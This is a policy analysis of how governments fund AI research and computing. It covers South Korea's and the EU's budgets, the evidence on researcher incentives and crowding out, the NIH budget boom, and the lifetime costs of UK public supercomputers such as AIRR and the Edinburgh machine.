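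Most of South Korea's AI money lies outside the research budget. The science ministry's AI spending would rise by 84 per cent to 9.4 trillion won, which is 57 per cent of the government's AI total. That total must therefore be about 16.5 trillion won, four times the AI line in the research budget. *South Korea eyes sharp boost in AI, future-tech funding in 2027* (Yoo, 2026) gives the increase across the government as 67 per cent. Some of the money would not normally count as science, including 250 billion won for a service meant to bring AI to the whole population, which three groups of companies will run, and 70 billion won to help smaller firms deal with AI-related threats.

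The science ministry's spending on other work grows much more slowly, though the rate depends on which 2026 budget is the baseline. MLex's *South Korea to sharply increase AI, future-tech funding in 2027* (2026) compares the ministry's planned 29.6 trillion won with its original 2026 budget of 23.8 trillion, a rise of 24.5 per cent. Money Today compares it with a supplementary budget passed during the year, a rise of 18.5 per cent. If the ministry's AI spending was 5.1 trillion won in 2026, the rest of its budget grows by 8 per cent from the first baseline and by less than 2 per cent from the second. The true figure depends on how much of the supplementary money went to AI.

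The South Korean government is also creating funds outside its ordinary budget. Financial News' *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI and proprietary model* (2026) reports a new special account of 2.6 trillion won for semiconductors. The Future Response Fund may be a larger change. KDI's *2026년 하반기 경제성장전략* (2026), a state economic institute's guide to the government's growth strategy, describes how the fund will save the extra tax revenue from the computer chip boom, which AI has helped to drive, and invest it over several years in advanced industries, skills, young people and the regions.

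This makes South Korea's approach difficult to copy. Total government spending would rise by 12.8 per cent in 2027, faster than research spending. Research's share of the total would fall from 4.9 to 4.8 per cent, although the government had aimed for 5 per cent by 2027, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency. Reaching the target would take about 1.5 trillion won more, nearly as much as the whole increase in the research budget's AI line. Scientists who miss out can reasonably blame the government's priorities rather than a shortage of money.

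### The European Union: gigafactories and Horizon Europe

The EU pays for supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a partnership between the EU, participating countries and private members. A 2024 change in the law let EuroHPC develop AI factories, which combine supercomputers with support for companies and researchers, as EUbusiness reported. In January 2026, national ministers added AI gigafactories to EuroHPC's work. These are meant for the largest models and need at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful AI factory. UKTIN's *European Council adopts position on the updated regulation to create AI gigafactories* quotes the Danish science minister on plans for up to five gigafactories.

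Private investors are supposed to pay for most of a gigafactory. Under the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the EU covers up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and one or more countries must at least match that. A consortium, which can include technology suppliers, pays the rest and all the running costs. For equipment worth €1 billion, the EU could pay €170 million, the host country the same, and the consortium €660 million. The European Commission argued in its proposal to the Council that public money was justified because researchers, public bodies and start-ups could use the machines.

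Making the consortium pay the running costs protects science funding, because no research programme is responsible for those costs at the outset. NSF, by contrast, pays to operate its large facilities from the account that also funds grants. The consortium would have to raise the money for electricity and repairs from customers or investors, and if it failed, governments might face pressure to step in.

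The EU's own contribution is another matter, because part of it comes from Horizon Europe, the programme that pays for most EU research grants. EuroHPC as a whole can receive up to €4,122 million from the EU:

| EU programme | Maximum, € million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Europe, for putting digital technology to use | 2,142 | 52% |
| Horizon Europe, for research | 1,660 | 40% |
| Connecting Europe Facility, for infrastructure networks | 320 | 8% |

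The January regulation raised the amounts that EuroHPC can take from all three programmes but did not enlarge Horizon Europe. Any extra money that EuroHPC takes from Horizon therefore leaves that much less for the rest of the programme. In that sense, the EU has redirected research money towards computing.

Counting the full €1,660 million would greatly overstate how much research money was redirected. That figure is a ceiling, and it covers EuroHPC's work since 2021, when it got its current legal basis, as well as the new gigafactories. EuroHPC also funds research. According to UKTIN, €160 million of the total is for quantum research, which the regulation moved from the main Horizon programme to EuroHPC. That money still goes largely to the scientists who were due to receive it. Some of the remaining €1,500 million will return to researchers as computing time, because the EU reserves part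 of its share of each gigafactory for projects it funds. This may leave a chemist who trains models better off, but it does not help a historian who needed money for an assistant's salary.

Quantum researchers also got a safeguard that other fields lack. A European Parliament summary describes a proposal to ringfence the €160 million and forbid transfers from it to high-performance computing. The final regulation still names the sum, but it sets no similar minimum for the rest of Horizon Europe. Horizon and the other two programmes can also give EuroHPC money above the ceiling, provided that other members at least match the additional amount.

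Countries can pay their share from many sources, such as regional development funds or science budgets, so their contributions may displace some other national spending without this appearing in the EU's accounts. The regulation also let governments use what remained of their grants from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, as long as they transferred the money to EuroHPC by 31 August 2026. That probably spared research budgets, but the deadline gave governments with unspent recovery money a reason to choose AI computing even if they would otherwise have preferred something else. If EuroHPC then rejects a country's gigafactory, the money still has to go to that project or to another AI or quantum investment.

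Some of these commitments will carry over into the next EU research programme, which starts in 2028. The EU can contribute to a gigafactory by agreeing in advance to buy computing time for at least five years, so a machine that opens in 2028 could commit public money until at least 2033. The regulation also allows contributions from other EU programmes, which again do not count towards the maximum, and a successor to Horizon Europe would presumably qualify. To protect grants after 2027, negotiators would need to include a limit on transfers in the new programme's own rules, because EuroHPC's rules do not contain one.

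### What each route protects, and at what price

Industrial and investment budgets have the best record of protecting the grants scientists already receive. Canada's councils would probably have faced the same 2 per cent saving without any AI programme, and the gigafactory rules limit public funding to about a third of the equipment cost and none of the running costs. These budgets protect existing grants better than future ones. A government can spend its new money on computing and present this as support for science while ordinary grants stand still, which is roughly Bains's complaint about Canada.

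Scientists also have less say over industrial money. Canada does not let for-profit companies apply directly to build its public supercomputer, though they can join as partners of universities or research institutes. In the EU, EuroHPC's governing board selects the gigafactories and decides how to use the EU's computing time, including for projects it considers strategic. Neither system works like a research council, where scientists judge each other's proposals. This would be a poor way to choose research topics, but it may be acceptable for a machine because many fields can use it.

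Parliaments can lose influence too. The European Parliament had to give an opinion on the gigafactory regulation, but the Council did not need its agreement. South Korea's Future Response Fund will hold money across several years. This should give projects more stability than annual budgets do, but it also gives legislators fewer occasions to reconsider those projects. After the 2024 cut, many Korean scientists might accept less legislative review in return for more stable grants, but the new fund offers that stability mainly to advanced industries.

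A larger research budget avoids most of these problems, since existing funders can distribute the money and other fields can grow alongside AI, but it is also the least secure option. Within three years, South Korea's research budget went from a cut deep enough to need "restoring" to two double-digit increases, and the extra tax revenue behind the government's current plans depends partly on chip sales. Even in good years, the average increase can hide slow growth in basic research, as it probably does in the 2027 bill.

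Governments with flat budgets move money from other research because this needs no new revenue. It does the most damage to other science, although legislators can in principle see what each field loses. The EU made those losses much harder to see by letting Horizon contribute beyond a published maximum. A government that can't raise its research total would probably do best to buy computers from its industrial budget, make that budget cover the running costs, and set a minimum for ordinary grants in advance. That minimum has to cover basic research and government laboratories as well as university grants, or the next cuts will fall on whichever it leaves out.

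## How researchers, prices and private funders respond to targeted money

Moving 5 per cent of a research budget to AI does not necessarily shift 5 per cent of the research. The funder in the earlier example, with a flat £1,000 million a year, doubles its AI line from £50 million to £100 million, so other fields lose £50 million. The amount of research done may change by less than this, both in AI and in other fields. Researchers may be reluctant to change subject, or may describe their existing work as AI. Pay and chip prices may rise, so that the money buys less. Companies may also change their research spending in response to the government's.

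### What it takes to change a scientist's subject

The most direct evidence comes from Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, who studied targeted calls at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Scientists propose their own questions in most NIH competitions, but in a targeted call NIH sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for proposals on a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children.

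Myers first asked whether winners did research they would not have done otherwise. Comparing winners with losers is usually misleading because winners tend to have stronger proposals, but NIH's funding system allows a fairer comparison. Reviewers score proposals on similar science together, but the proposals then compete for money within separate institutes, such as the National Cancer Institute, according to the online appendix to Myers's *The Elasticity of Science*. Two equally good proposals can therefore have different chances of being funded because one institute has less money that year. On this comparison, winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years, as Myers (2019) reported in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*.

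Myers then estimated how much money it takes to make a scientist change direction, using data on how much NIH offered in each call, how close each scientist's earlier work was to the subject, and who applied. Scientists who pass over a generous call on a distant subject but apply for a smaller one close to their own work show how much they value staying with their current subject. Myers found that a scientist would expect about $4 million for taking on a project 30 per cent different from earlier work. Changes of that size are common, but NIH's usual grants are much smaller.

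According to an earlier version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation in subject took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers considered one standard deviation a small difference. Offering more money attracted applicants, but closeness to their existing work mattered far more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 per cent for closeness affected applications roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

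These results suggest that an AI call will mostly attract people who already work on AI or close to it. At $4 million each, $100 million would shift the research of only 25 scientists by 30 per cent. The $4 million figure comes from biomedical laboratories and may be too high for AI, because a chemist can often adopt machine learning and keep studying the same molecules. Calls for AI in other sciences should therefore cost less per scientist redirected than calls for research on AI itself.

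The difficulty of changing fields also affects the fields whose funding is cut to create an AI line. If particle physicists can't easily become AI researchers, AI groups grow while physics groups shrink, and some of the people who lose their posts leave research. If the move were easier, many of those who lost grants would switch to AI, and the country would keep their skills in use. Myers pointed out that hardly any funder pays scientists simply to change the focus of their laboratories. A government that wants more AI researchers quickly might do better to pay for a year of retraining than to issue another call for results.

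The published version of *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) found that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost of these grants. That is a good reason for a single funder to issue targeted calls. It is a weaker reason for a whole country, because a productive scientist who answers an AI call has less time for the research they would otherwise have done.

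### Relabelling

Changing subject can cost millions, while changing a title costs nothing, so any AI call tempts scientists to relabel existing work.

Counting AI terms in grant titles or abstracts is the easiest way to look for relabelling, but the count can rise for several reasons. A biologist may have started to use machine learning, may have used it for years and only now mention it, or may mention it while doing the same work as before. The funder may also have chosen more applicants from computer science. Comparing each scientist's new proposals with their earlier ones would remove the effect of that choice. Showing whether the work itself has changed requires other evidence, such as whom the group hired, how much computing time it used and which methods it describes in later papers.

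Although its subject is not AI, the draft paper *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) examined 21 targeted funding calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research issued between 2011 and 2018. It compared the text of each call with papers by winners, unsuccessful applicants and similar scientists who had not applied. Applicants' papers moved towards the subject of the call more than non-applicants' papers did. But winners' papers moved no faster than those of unsuccessful applicants, and differences in how much each group published did not explain this.

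If the money had redirected research, winners should have moved further toward the subject than losers. The losers may have found other funding for the same idea, or become interested in the subject while writing the proposal. People may also have applied because they were already moving toward the subject, in which case the foundation paid for a change that was happening anyway.

Myers did find a difference between winners and losers, and that comparison is the better guide to a grant's effect because it relies on differences in institutes' budgets that were unrelated to the proposals. The Swedish study adds a group of non-applicants, without whom the change of subject among losers would be easy to miss. Both studies identify a published paper's subject from the terms attached to it or the words in it, so a scientist who used a call's vocabulary in papers as well as proposals could appear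 to have changed subject without doing so.

### Scarce people and scarce chips

Even when researchers do take up AI, some of the extra money may go on higher prices. Most research spending is salaries, and training a scientist takes years, so in the short run a government that spends more on research competes for roughly the same number of people. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used survey data on the pay of American scientists and engineers and found that federal research spending raised their wages significantly, and that conventional estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high.

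The size of the effect depends on how strongly the supply of researchers responds to pay. Let *e* be the percentage by which the amount of work on offer rises when pay rises by 1 per cent. Spending on staff is pay multiplied by the amount of work, so for small changes it grows by about (1 + *e*) times the growth in pay. The share of extra spending that goes on higher pay is then:

1 / (1 + e)

If *e* is 0.5, two-thirds of the extra money raises pay and one-third buys more research. If *e* is 2, the shares are reversed.

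The pattern across professions supports Goolsbee's explanation. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (Postrel, 1999) reports that the study covered 1968 to 1994, when much federal research money went to defence. Pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, but not for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence. A general rise in engineers' pay would have reached both groups. Companies without federal contracts also had to pay the higher wages, so they could afford less research of their own.

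Public AI money is unlikely to raise AI researchers' pay in the way Goolsbee described, because governments are much smaller buyers than companies. Private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to CSIS, while the federal government counted $3.9 billion of AI research that year. Doubling the federal figure would have added about 3.5 per cent to the two combined. The comparison is rough, because private investment also pays for buildings and products, but it suggests that companies now do more than governments to bid up the pay of people who can build AI systems. Universities have to match that pay, hire less experienced staff or leave posts empty, so a million pounds would pay for fewer researchers in AI than in a field where companies do not compete for them.

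The same reasoning applies to the chips that academics already find hard to get. A public buyer that orders a few thousand has little influence on the price, but must pay more if companies' demand pushes it up. If chips take half of a fixed programme budget and their price rises by 20 per cent, the programme buys 9 per cent less in total.

Higher pay should eventually attract more researchers, but perhaps too slowly for a fast-growing AI budget line. *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D* (Campbell, Nelson and colleagues, 2026), a US Congressional Budget Office working paper, reproduces evidence that after an increase in federal non-defence research funding, the number of new science and engineering doctorates hardly changes for about six years and peaks after about ten. The total number of researchers rises sooner, but the gain disappears by about the tenth year. UKRI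 plans to more than double its AI budget line in three years, which is less time than most of its new doctoral students will need to finish.

Relabelling and price rises together can considerably reduce the growth in AI research in the opening example. Suppose that £10 million of the extra £50 million goes to existing work in other fields that has been relabelled as AI, and that the cost of AI research rises by 10 per cent. The funder then spends £90 million on actual AI research, which buys what £82 million bought before. AI research grows by £32 million at the old prices instead of £50 million, while other fields lose £40 million of work. The £8 million difference between that loss and the growth in AI research goes to staff and suppliers through higher prices.

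### Whether company money follows or retreats

A public grant can lead a company to spend more on research, for instance by giving it new knowledge to build on. It can also pay for work the company would have funded itself. David, Hall and Toole (1999) reviewed 33 sets of results on this question in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* and called the findings "ambivalent". In 11 of the 33, public money on balance replaced private money.

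Whether studies found that public money replaced private money depended heavily on what they compared. Among studies of companies or parts of companies, 9 out of 19 found replacement, but only 2 out of 14 studies of industries and whole economies did. The results for industries look more encouraging than they should, because a promising technology attracts governments and companies at the same time. Also, if public spending raises scientists' pay, a company that employs the same number of them reports higher research spending, which looks as though public money had attracted private money.

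David and colleagues also explain why governments end up paying for research that companies would have funded anyway. Officials who need to show successes tend to choose projects with good commercial prospects, and companies lobby for subsidies where they expect to profit. Both pressures are likely to be strong in AI. But lower company spending does not always mean less research. A study in the review found that American chip makers spent less on their own research after joining a government-supported consortium, and suggested that they had stopped duplicating each other's work.

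Most studies since 2000 have found that public research funding attracts private funding. Campbell and colleagues estimate that an extra dollar of federal research funding outside defence raises research spending by companies and by state and local governments by 25 cents. They rely mainly on one study of how spending responds to changes in congressional funding, and they warn that most other estimates are hard to convert into a comparable figure.

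That estimate applies to additional money. A government that moves a dollar to AI from another field also has to consider how companies react to the cut. If they respond as strongly to a cut as to an increase, the 25 cents gained in AI is lost in the other field.

Companies may respond more strongly to a cut in government research funding than to an increase. David and colleagues describe interviews about energy research at 25 companies, which raised their own spending by 6 cents over two years for each extra government dollar and reduced it by 44 cents over three years for each dollar cut. If companies responded the same way in AI and in the field that lost the money, moving a dollar to AI would reduce company research spending by 38 cents overall. Interviews about energy research before 1984 can't supply a figure for AI, but they are a reason not to assume that increases in company spending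 in one field offset decreases in the other.

Some of the loss could also take years to appear. Another study in the same review found that public basic research led drug companies to spend more on their own research six to eight years later. A 10 per cent larger stock of public research was associated with about 5 per cent more company research. If a government cut funding for basic biology in 2027 to pay for AI, the effect on drug companies might not show until the mid-2030s, when few people would connect it to the cut.

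CSIS argues that public and private AI research support each other, because governments pay for early ideas and companies mainly for later development. This is plausible and consistent with the research since 2000. But AI companies have enough money to pay for early-stage research too when they expect to profit from it, so governments are more likely than in most sciences to fund work that companies would have done anyway. Theoretical particle physics has no comparable private funder to replace public money after a cut.

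National totals will not show how much other money federal AI research funding attracts. If each federal dollar attracted 25 cents, all the federal AI research of 2024 would have attracted about $1 billion, less than 1 per cent of that year's private investment in AI. Private investment changes by far more than that each year, so nobody could detect the effect in the totals. Following companies that narrowly won or lost public AI grants would be more informative.

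### The NIH boom and its end

When an AI budget line grows, other fields lose money, and AI researchers can suffer once the growth stops. Congress doubled NIH's budget from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003 and then almost froze it. The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen examined the consequences in "Be Careful What You Wish For" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2008). Adjusted for the rising cost of biomedical research, the budget grew by 66 per cent. By 2007, it bought about 11 per cent less than at its peak in 2004.

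Freeman and Van Reenen compare laboratories with companies that build factories. When demand grows quickly, companies order a lot of new equipment, and once they have enough, orders collapse even if demand stays high. In research, new hires are the equivalent of that equipment. Senior scientists used the extra money to take on doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who finished their training when the budget could no longer support them.

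During the boom, NIH funded about a quarter of applications. It cut the number of new awards by 20 per cent from 2003 to 2006, yet researchers submitted more proposals because those at risk of losing their laboratories applied repeatedly. By 2007, successful applicants needed about two proposals for each award. *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators* reports that success rates fell to historic lows in the decade after 2003, and attributes this partly to the 2008 recession and the federal spending cuts of 2013.

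The boom did not produce many secure jobs either. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* describes a rapid rise in postdoctoral researchers, many of them trained abroad, without a matching rise in permanent faculty posts. Medical schools increased their faculty with doctorates by 48 per cent between 1993 and 2004, according to *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows*. However, Sampat (2023), in *Doubling Down*, notes that many of the young researchers hired in those years depended on "soft money", meaning salaries that last only as long as the grants that fund them.

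Some of the difficulties had other causes. The average age at which scientists won their first major NIH grant had been rising since 1970, when it was 35.2, and reached 42.9 in 2005. Companies also hired many people for whom universities had no room. In a group of elite fellows who began postdoctoral work between 1992 and 1994, more ended up in industry than in tenured or tenure-track research posts.

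Young AI researchers will probably have a similar way out as long as companies want them. Their position would be much worse if private investment fell just as public budgets stopped growing, because public and private employers would cut back at once. In Britain, a doctoral student who starts on UKRI's AI money in 2027 will probably look for a job in about 2031, after the current settlement has ended. A biologist or physicist of the same age may face the shortage sooner, because the AI budget line starts to take money from other fields while it is still growing.

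Freeman and Van Reenen recommend slower, steadier growth. They also suggest adding a small sum to each grant for universities to save and use to support researchers when budgets level off. Sampat also prefers gradual increases, and judges the effects of the doubling "mixed, at best". Neither proves that slower growth would have produced more science, though Freeman and Van Reenen note that the number of American biomedical papers grew no faster during the boom than before it.

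### A test for displacement

The NIH boom also shows how researchers could test whether an AI budget line has displaced other work. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* treats the doubling of the NIH budget as a natural experiment. The increase surprised biomedical researchers, so they had not adjusted their plans in advance, and fields that did not receive the money provide a comparison.

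A test of whether AI funding displaces other research also needs a comparison group. Suppose the number of physics researchers falls by 10 per cent in a country with a fast-growing AI budget line, and by 6 per cent in similar countries without one. Rising energy bills or a weak job market may explain the shared 6 per cent. The AI line can then explain the other 4 percentage points, provided nothing else important differed between the countries. Within one country, it is better to compare fields that share a budget heading with the AI line to fields that do not. Comparing physics with chemistry under the same flat budget would be less useful, because both may have lost money to the AI line.

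The test also needs a date on which AI funding changed and little else did. Neither April 2026 in Britain nor the years since 2024 at NSF would be suitable, because too much else was changing at both funders. Several years of earlier figures would help in both countries by showing whether a field was already declining before the AI budget line grew, as the physics council's finances were.

The outcomes have to be ones that retitling a grant can't change. Counts of people employed, doctoral students admitted or hours of telescope time would show a loss even if every remaining grant mentioned AI. Following the scientists who lose funding would be particularly useful. If most of them are doing AI research five years later, the money has moved research from other subjects into AI. If most have left science, the country has lost research that the growth of AI may not replace.

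Funders could make such tests much easier. David and colleagues concluded that the evidence would probably improve greatly only if governments designed their programmes with evaluation in mind. A funder that has to take money from several programmes to pay for AI could cut them in different years, in an order chosen by lot. For a year or two, evaluators could then estimate the effect of the cuts by comparing the programmes already cut with those still waiting.

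## Public computing infrastructure: the need, the cost and the alternatives

Britain plans to spend up to £2 billion on public computing by 2030, according to DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025). More than £1 billion of that is for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which gives researchers, small companies and public bodies free time on machines built around AI chips. Up to £750 million is for the Edinburgh supercomputer. The total is larger than UKRI's four-year AI budget line, though the two overlap.

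A temporary shortage of chips is a weak reason for a government to build its own computing cluster, because the purchase also commits it to years of electricity bills and salaries. After about five years, the government has to decide whether to pay for a new cluster.

### How universities fell behind

The best-known evidence of a lasting need is now several years old and concerns the gap between universities and companies. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) analysed 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences. They started from a 2012 image-recognition contest whose winners surprised the field by showing how well neural networks performed when trained on graphics chips. They then used conferences on other subjects, such as software engineering, to estimate how many papers each group would have published at AI conferences without this change.

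By one estimate, large technology companies published 44 extra papers a year at each AI conference, and universities in the world's top 50 published 40 extra. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer. A public cluster that mostly served the top 50 would therefore do little for the universities that published less.

The study gives stronger evidence that AI conferences changed after 2012 than that chips caused the change. Companies also had more data and were hiring academics. Large firms recruited 180 faculty members from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, according to a count cited by Ahmed and Wahed. They infer computing's role from the topics each group published on.

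In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) selected from 650 notable models those in the top quarter for computing used, compared with other models of the same period. Academic laboratories produced about 65 per cent of these models in the early 2010s but only about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. In 2022, companies working alone produced 81 per cent. In 2,333 papers from a leading conference in 2021, teams with company members reported using hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams.

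Academia's smaller share of the largest models is not necessarily a loss to science. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that academic research is more varied and does not always need much computing, while companies have commercial reasons to keep scaling up methods that already work.

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions about the AI chips available to them. Most could use between one and eight chips for days at a time, and the better equipped had them for weeks. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at 3 out of 5 or lower, and one respondent reported waiting two to three days for chips. Only 15 per cent had any budget for renting chips. The survey spread through social media and academic chat groups in April 2024, so people frustrated by a lack of chips may have been more likely to answer.

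Khandelwal and colleagues also measured what such equipment could do. The developers of one language model with a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) had trained it on 64 chips for three days. The researchers found that four A100s, a common data-centre chip at the time, could repeat the training in 18 days. A doctoral student can wait 18 days for one result, but a careful comparison of training methods may need ten or twenty such runs.

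### What a public machine can offer

Comparisons of this kind are probably the best reason to give academics more chips. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a 2021 model that links images with text. Researchers first credited its success mainly to the way it was trained to match the two, but better-controlled experiments showed three years later that they had overestimated the method's role. A company with a working product has little reason to pay for such experiments, although everyone who builds on the method benefits from them.

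A public cluster lets outside researchers examine company models that have been released for download, but it doesn't give them access to the internals of models that companies keep private. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore recommend combining public computing with outside audits and controlled access to company systems. Where secrecy is the obstacle, a government should seek an access agreement before it buys chips, since the agreement costs much less.

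Ownership also gives a government some control over who uses a machine and when. DSIT has guaranteed AIRR time to the AI Security Institute and to the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British start-ups. No cloud company can withdraw that time or raise its price. But Isambard-AI in Bristol, the larger of the first two AIRR machines, uses Nvidia chips, and Dawn in Cambridge uses Intel chips, so Britain still depends on American suppliers when either machine needs replacing.

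Some research has no likely commercial sponsor. Besiroglu and colleagues give the examples of models for neglected tropical diseases and for languages with little digital text. A study for the British government by the consultancy Technopolis found that references to AI in arts and humanities research had risen by more than 200 per cent in five years, faster than in any other discipline (reported in Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). Technopolis concluded that future demand would spread across many fields. But its figures count references to AI, not use of chips, and many historians who mention AI will never need a supercomputer. A field that starts with few references can also triple them easily.

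### Demand in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 DSIT described Britain's public research computers as routinely oversubscribed, and expected most to reach the end of their lives within 18 months. AIRR eased some of the shortage. Salmon reported that London Economics, which evaluated AIRR's first phase for the government, counted 414 projects from 43 universities and found capacity sufficient. But by the end of the evaluation, demand already appeared to be reaching the machines' limits.

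Start-ups explain much of the change. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million chip-hours. One chip-hour is one chip running for an hour. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips and Dawn has 1,024, the latter figure from the University of Cambridge's *Access to Dawn*. If neither machine ever stopped, the two could supply in a year:

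(5,448 + 1,024) × 8,760 hours = 56.7 million chip-hours

Three months of requests from start-ups would therefore have filled both machines for 14 months. People ask for more of something when it is free, so the true need is smaller. DSIT and UKRI have funded another machine, Zenith, at Cambridge. But the government responded to the requests by doubling the AIRR time for these start-ups, which leaves less for universities unless total capacity grows quickly enough.

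Researchers who get time on AIRR can get a lot of it. The *AI open access call*, a government invitation that closed in July 2026, offered each project between 50,000 and 1.4 million chip-hours on Isambard-AI. Spread over six months, the minimum equals about 11 chips running day and night. Few researchers can have this much at once. Another call, from UKRI, offered 2 million chip-hours in total, enough for 40 projects if each took the minimum.

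Forecasts of demand are much less reliable than these counts. Technopolis expects British demand for AI computing, measured in hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, to rise from 33–40 billion a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. The starting figure is hard to believe, because it implies at least 3.8 million H100s running continuously. Technopolis also estimates that national facilities meet about 15 per cent of demand, yet the two original AIRR machines could supply less than 0.2 per cent of 33 billion hours. The 15 per cent may instead describe the people who answered its survey, many of whom already used national facilities. Neither estimate is a sound basis for deciding how large a public cluster should be.

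### What a cluster costs over its life

Ministers usually announce the price of building a machine. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), which invites organisations to host a new £750 million AIRR machine, gives a better idea of the full cost. Hosts have to estimate what they would spend on land, a power connection, transformers, generators, cooling, network links and security, plus annual electricity and staff costs. EPCC (2026), the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, reports that cooling and electrical equipment take up about 70 per cent of the space in the university's new supercomputer building.

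AIRR's first phase allows a rough calculation of the cost per chip-hour. The government invested £250 million in this phase, which consisted of Isambard-AI and Dawn. Suppose that the machines last five years and together draw 6 megawatts, including cooling, at 20p per kilowatt-hour, and that staff, repairs and user support cost £10 million a year. These running costs are assumptions, not published figures.

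Electricity then costs £53 million over five years and the other running costs come to £50 million, for a total of £353 million. The machines could supply 283 million chip-hours in that time, at £1.24 each. No machine is busy all the time, and idle hours raise the cost of the hours that researchers use:

| Share of available time in use | Cost per chip-hour used |
|---|---|
| 100% | £1.24 |
| 80% | £1.55 |
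| 50% | £2.49 |

If the £250 million already covers some running costs, the true figures are lower.

Reserving a machine with eight A100 chips from Amazon's cloud service for five years cost about $650,000 in 2024, or $1.86 per chip-hour, according to Khandelwal and colleagues. Buying one cost less than $200,000. Isambard-AI's chips are newer, from the same generation as the H100. In the researchers' tests, four H100s trained the billion-parameter model in 8 days, compared with 18 on A100s. Renting enough A100 time to do one H100-hour of work therefore cost about $4.20, or £3.20 at $1.30 to the pound. That is about twice the estimated cost of AIRR at 80 per cent use.

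The comparison depends heavily on the rental price. If a cloud company charged £3.20 an hour, and only for the hours researchers used, AIRR would be cheaper as long as it was busy at least 39 per cent of the time. At £1.50 an hour, it would have to be busy 83 per cent of the time. A government renting for a whole country could probably negotiate a much better price than Amazon's 2024 rate for a single machine. Owning a cluster is likely to save money if researchers keep it full, but poor management could easily erase the saving.

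Renting makes more sense for work that comes in bursts, and it means the government doesn't have to wait for a building. DSIT plans to use both, with its own machines for training models and cloud services for peaks in demand and for running finished models. In a 2026 pilot, it offered about 20 small companies up to £400,000 each in cloud credits (*Cloud access call*, 2026). At the 2024 price, £400,000 would buy about 125,000 H100-hours. Most of the academics in Khandelwal's survey could not have rented any, because they had no money for cloud services, though some had money for equipment. A funder could help them without building anything if it let them spend grants on rented time.

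### Edinburgh's delays and later bills

Edinburgh's researchers have waited longer than planned for their supercomputer. The government shelved it in 2024, then announced £750 million for it on 11 June 2025 (EPCC, *Press releases*). Labour and the previous government still disagree about whether anyone had set aside money for the earlier version. In November 2025, EPCC (2025) hoped to deploy the machine by mid-2027. By autumn 2026, it expected to name the supplier in early 2027 and start the service in the first quarter of 2028.

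UKRI ended service on the old machine, ARCHER2, in November 2026, leaving a gap before the new one starts that the National Audit Office put at 13 months, according to Computer Weekly. UKRI believes it can limit the effects on researchers, but Mark Parsons, EPCC's director, called the decision inexplicable.

The gap shows how computing can compete with other research for funding. The engineering and environment councils had funded ARCHER2 as a shared service, according to London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2* (2026). According to UKRI's *Applying to use high performance computing services*, applicants to the environment council who now want to use a commercial service must include its full cost in their proposals. If the council's budget stays the same, it can fund fewer projects or fewer people on each project.

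The new supercomputer will cost more to run. It will have 24 megawatts available, about 14 times the average consumption of Edinburgh Airport. If it drew that much all year at 20p per kilowatt-hour, electricity would cost £42 million. That is nearly as much as the £45 million that UKRI has allotted to the arts and humanities council in 2029–30 for projects that researchers propose. Each 5p rise in the unit price would add £10.5 million a year. The machine will not always run at full power, so the actual bill should be somewhat lower.

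The National Audit Office expects the £750 million to cover building the machine and running it for five years, until early 2033. But UKRI's budget spreads the whole sum over the four years to March 2030. Unless UKRI pays suppliers in advance or carries money forward, the last three years of running costs will have to come from the next settlement. By then ministers will be reluctant to switch the machine off, so they will find it easier to cut grants. STFC, which is cutting its own computing, already struggles to run the facilities it has built.

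The new AIRR machine carries a similar risk. Its £750 million budget is for building the system, and DSIT says only that it "may" allocate more for running costs. At 20 to 30 megawatts, electricity alone could cost £35 million to £53 million a year. Finding a site with enough power may be just as difficult. Britain's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until the 2030s for it (Euronews, *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s for enough power*, 2026).

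### How fast capacity ages

Public machines also fall in the world rankings while they are running. Isambard-AI was the eleventh most powerful supercomputer in the world in November 2025 and the fifteenth a year later. Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. Both fell because other countries and companies installed more powerful machines.

DSIT wants AIRR to grow twentyfold, from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 in 2030. (An exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second.) That is an increase of about 1.8 times a year. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide grows by about 2.5 times a year. If both rates continue for five years, AIRR's share of the total changes by:

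20 / 2.5⁵ = 20 / 97.7 = 0.20

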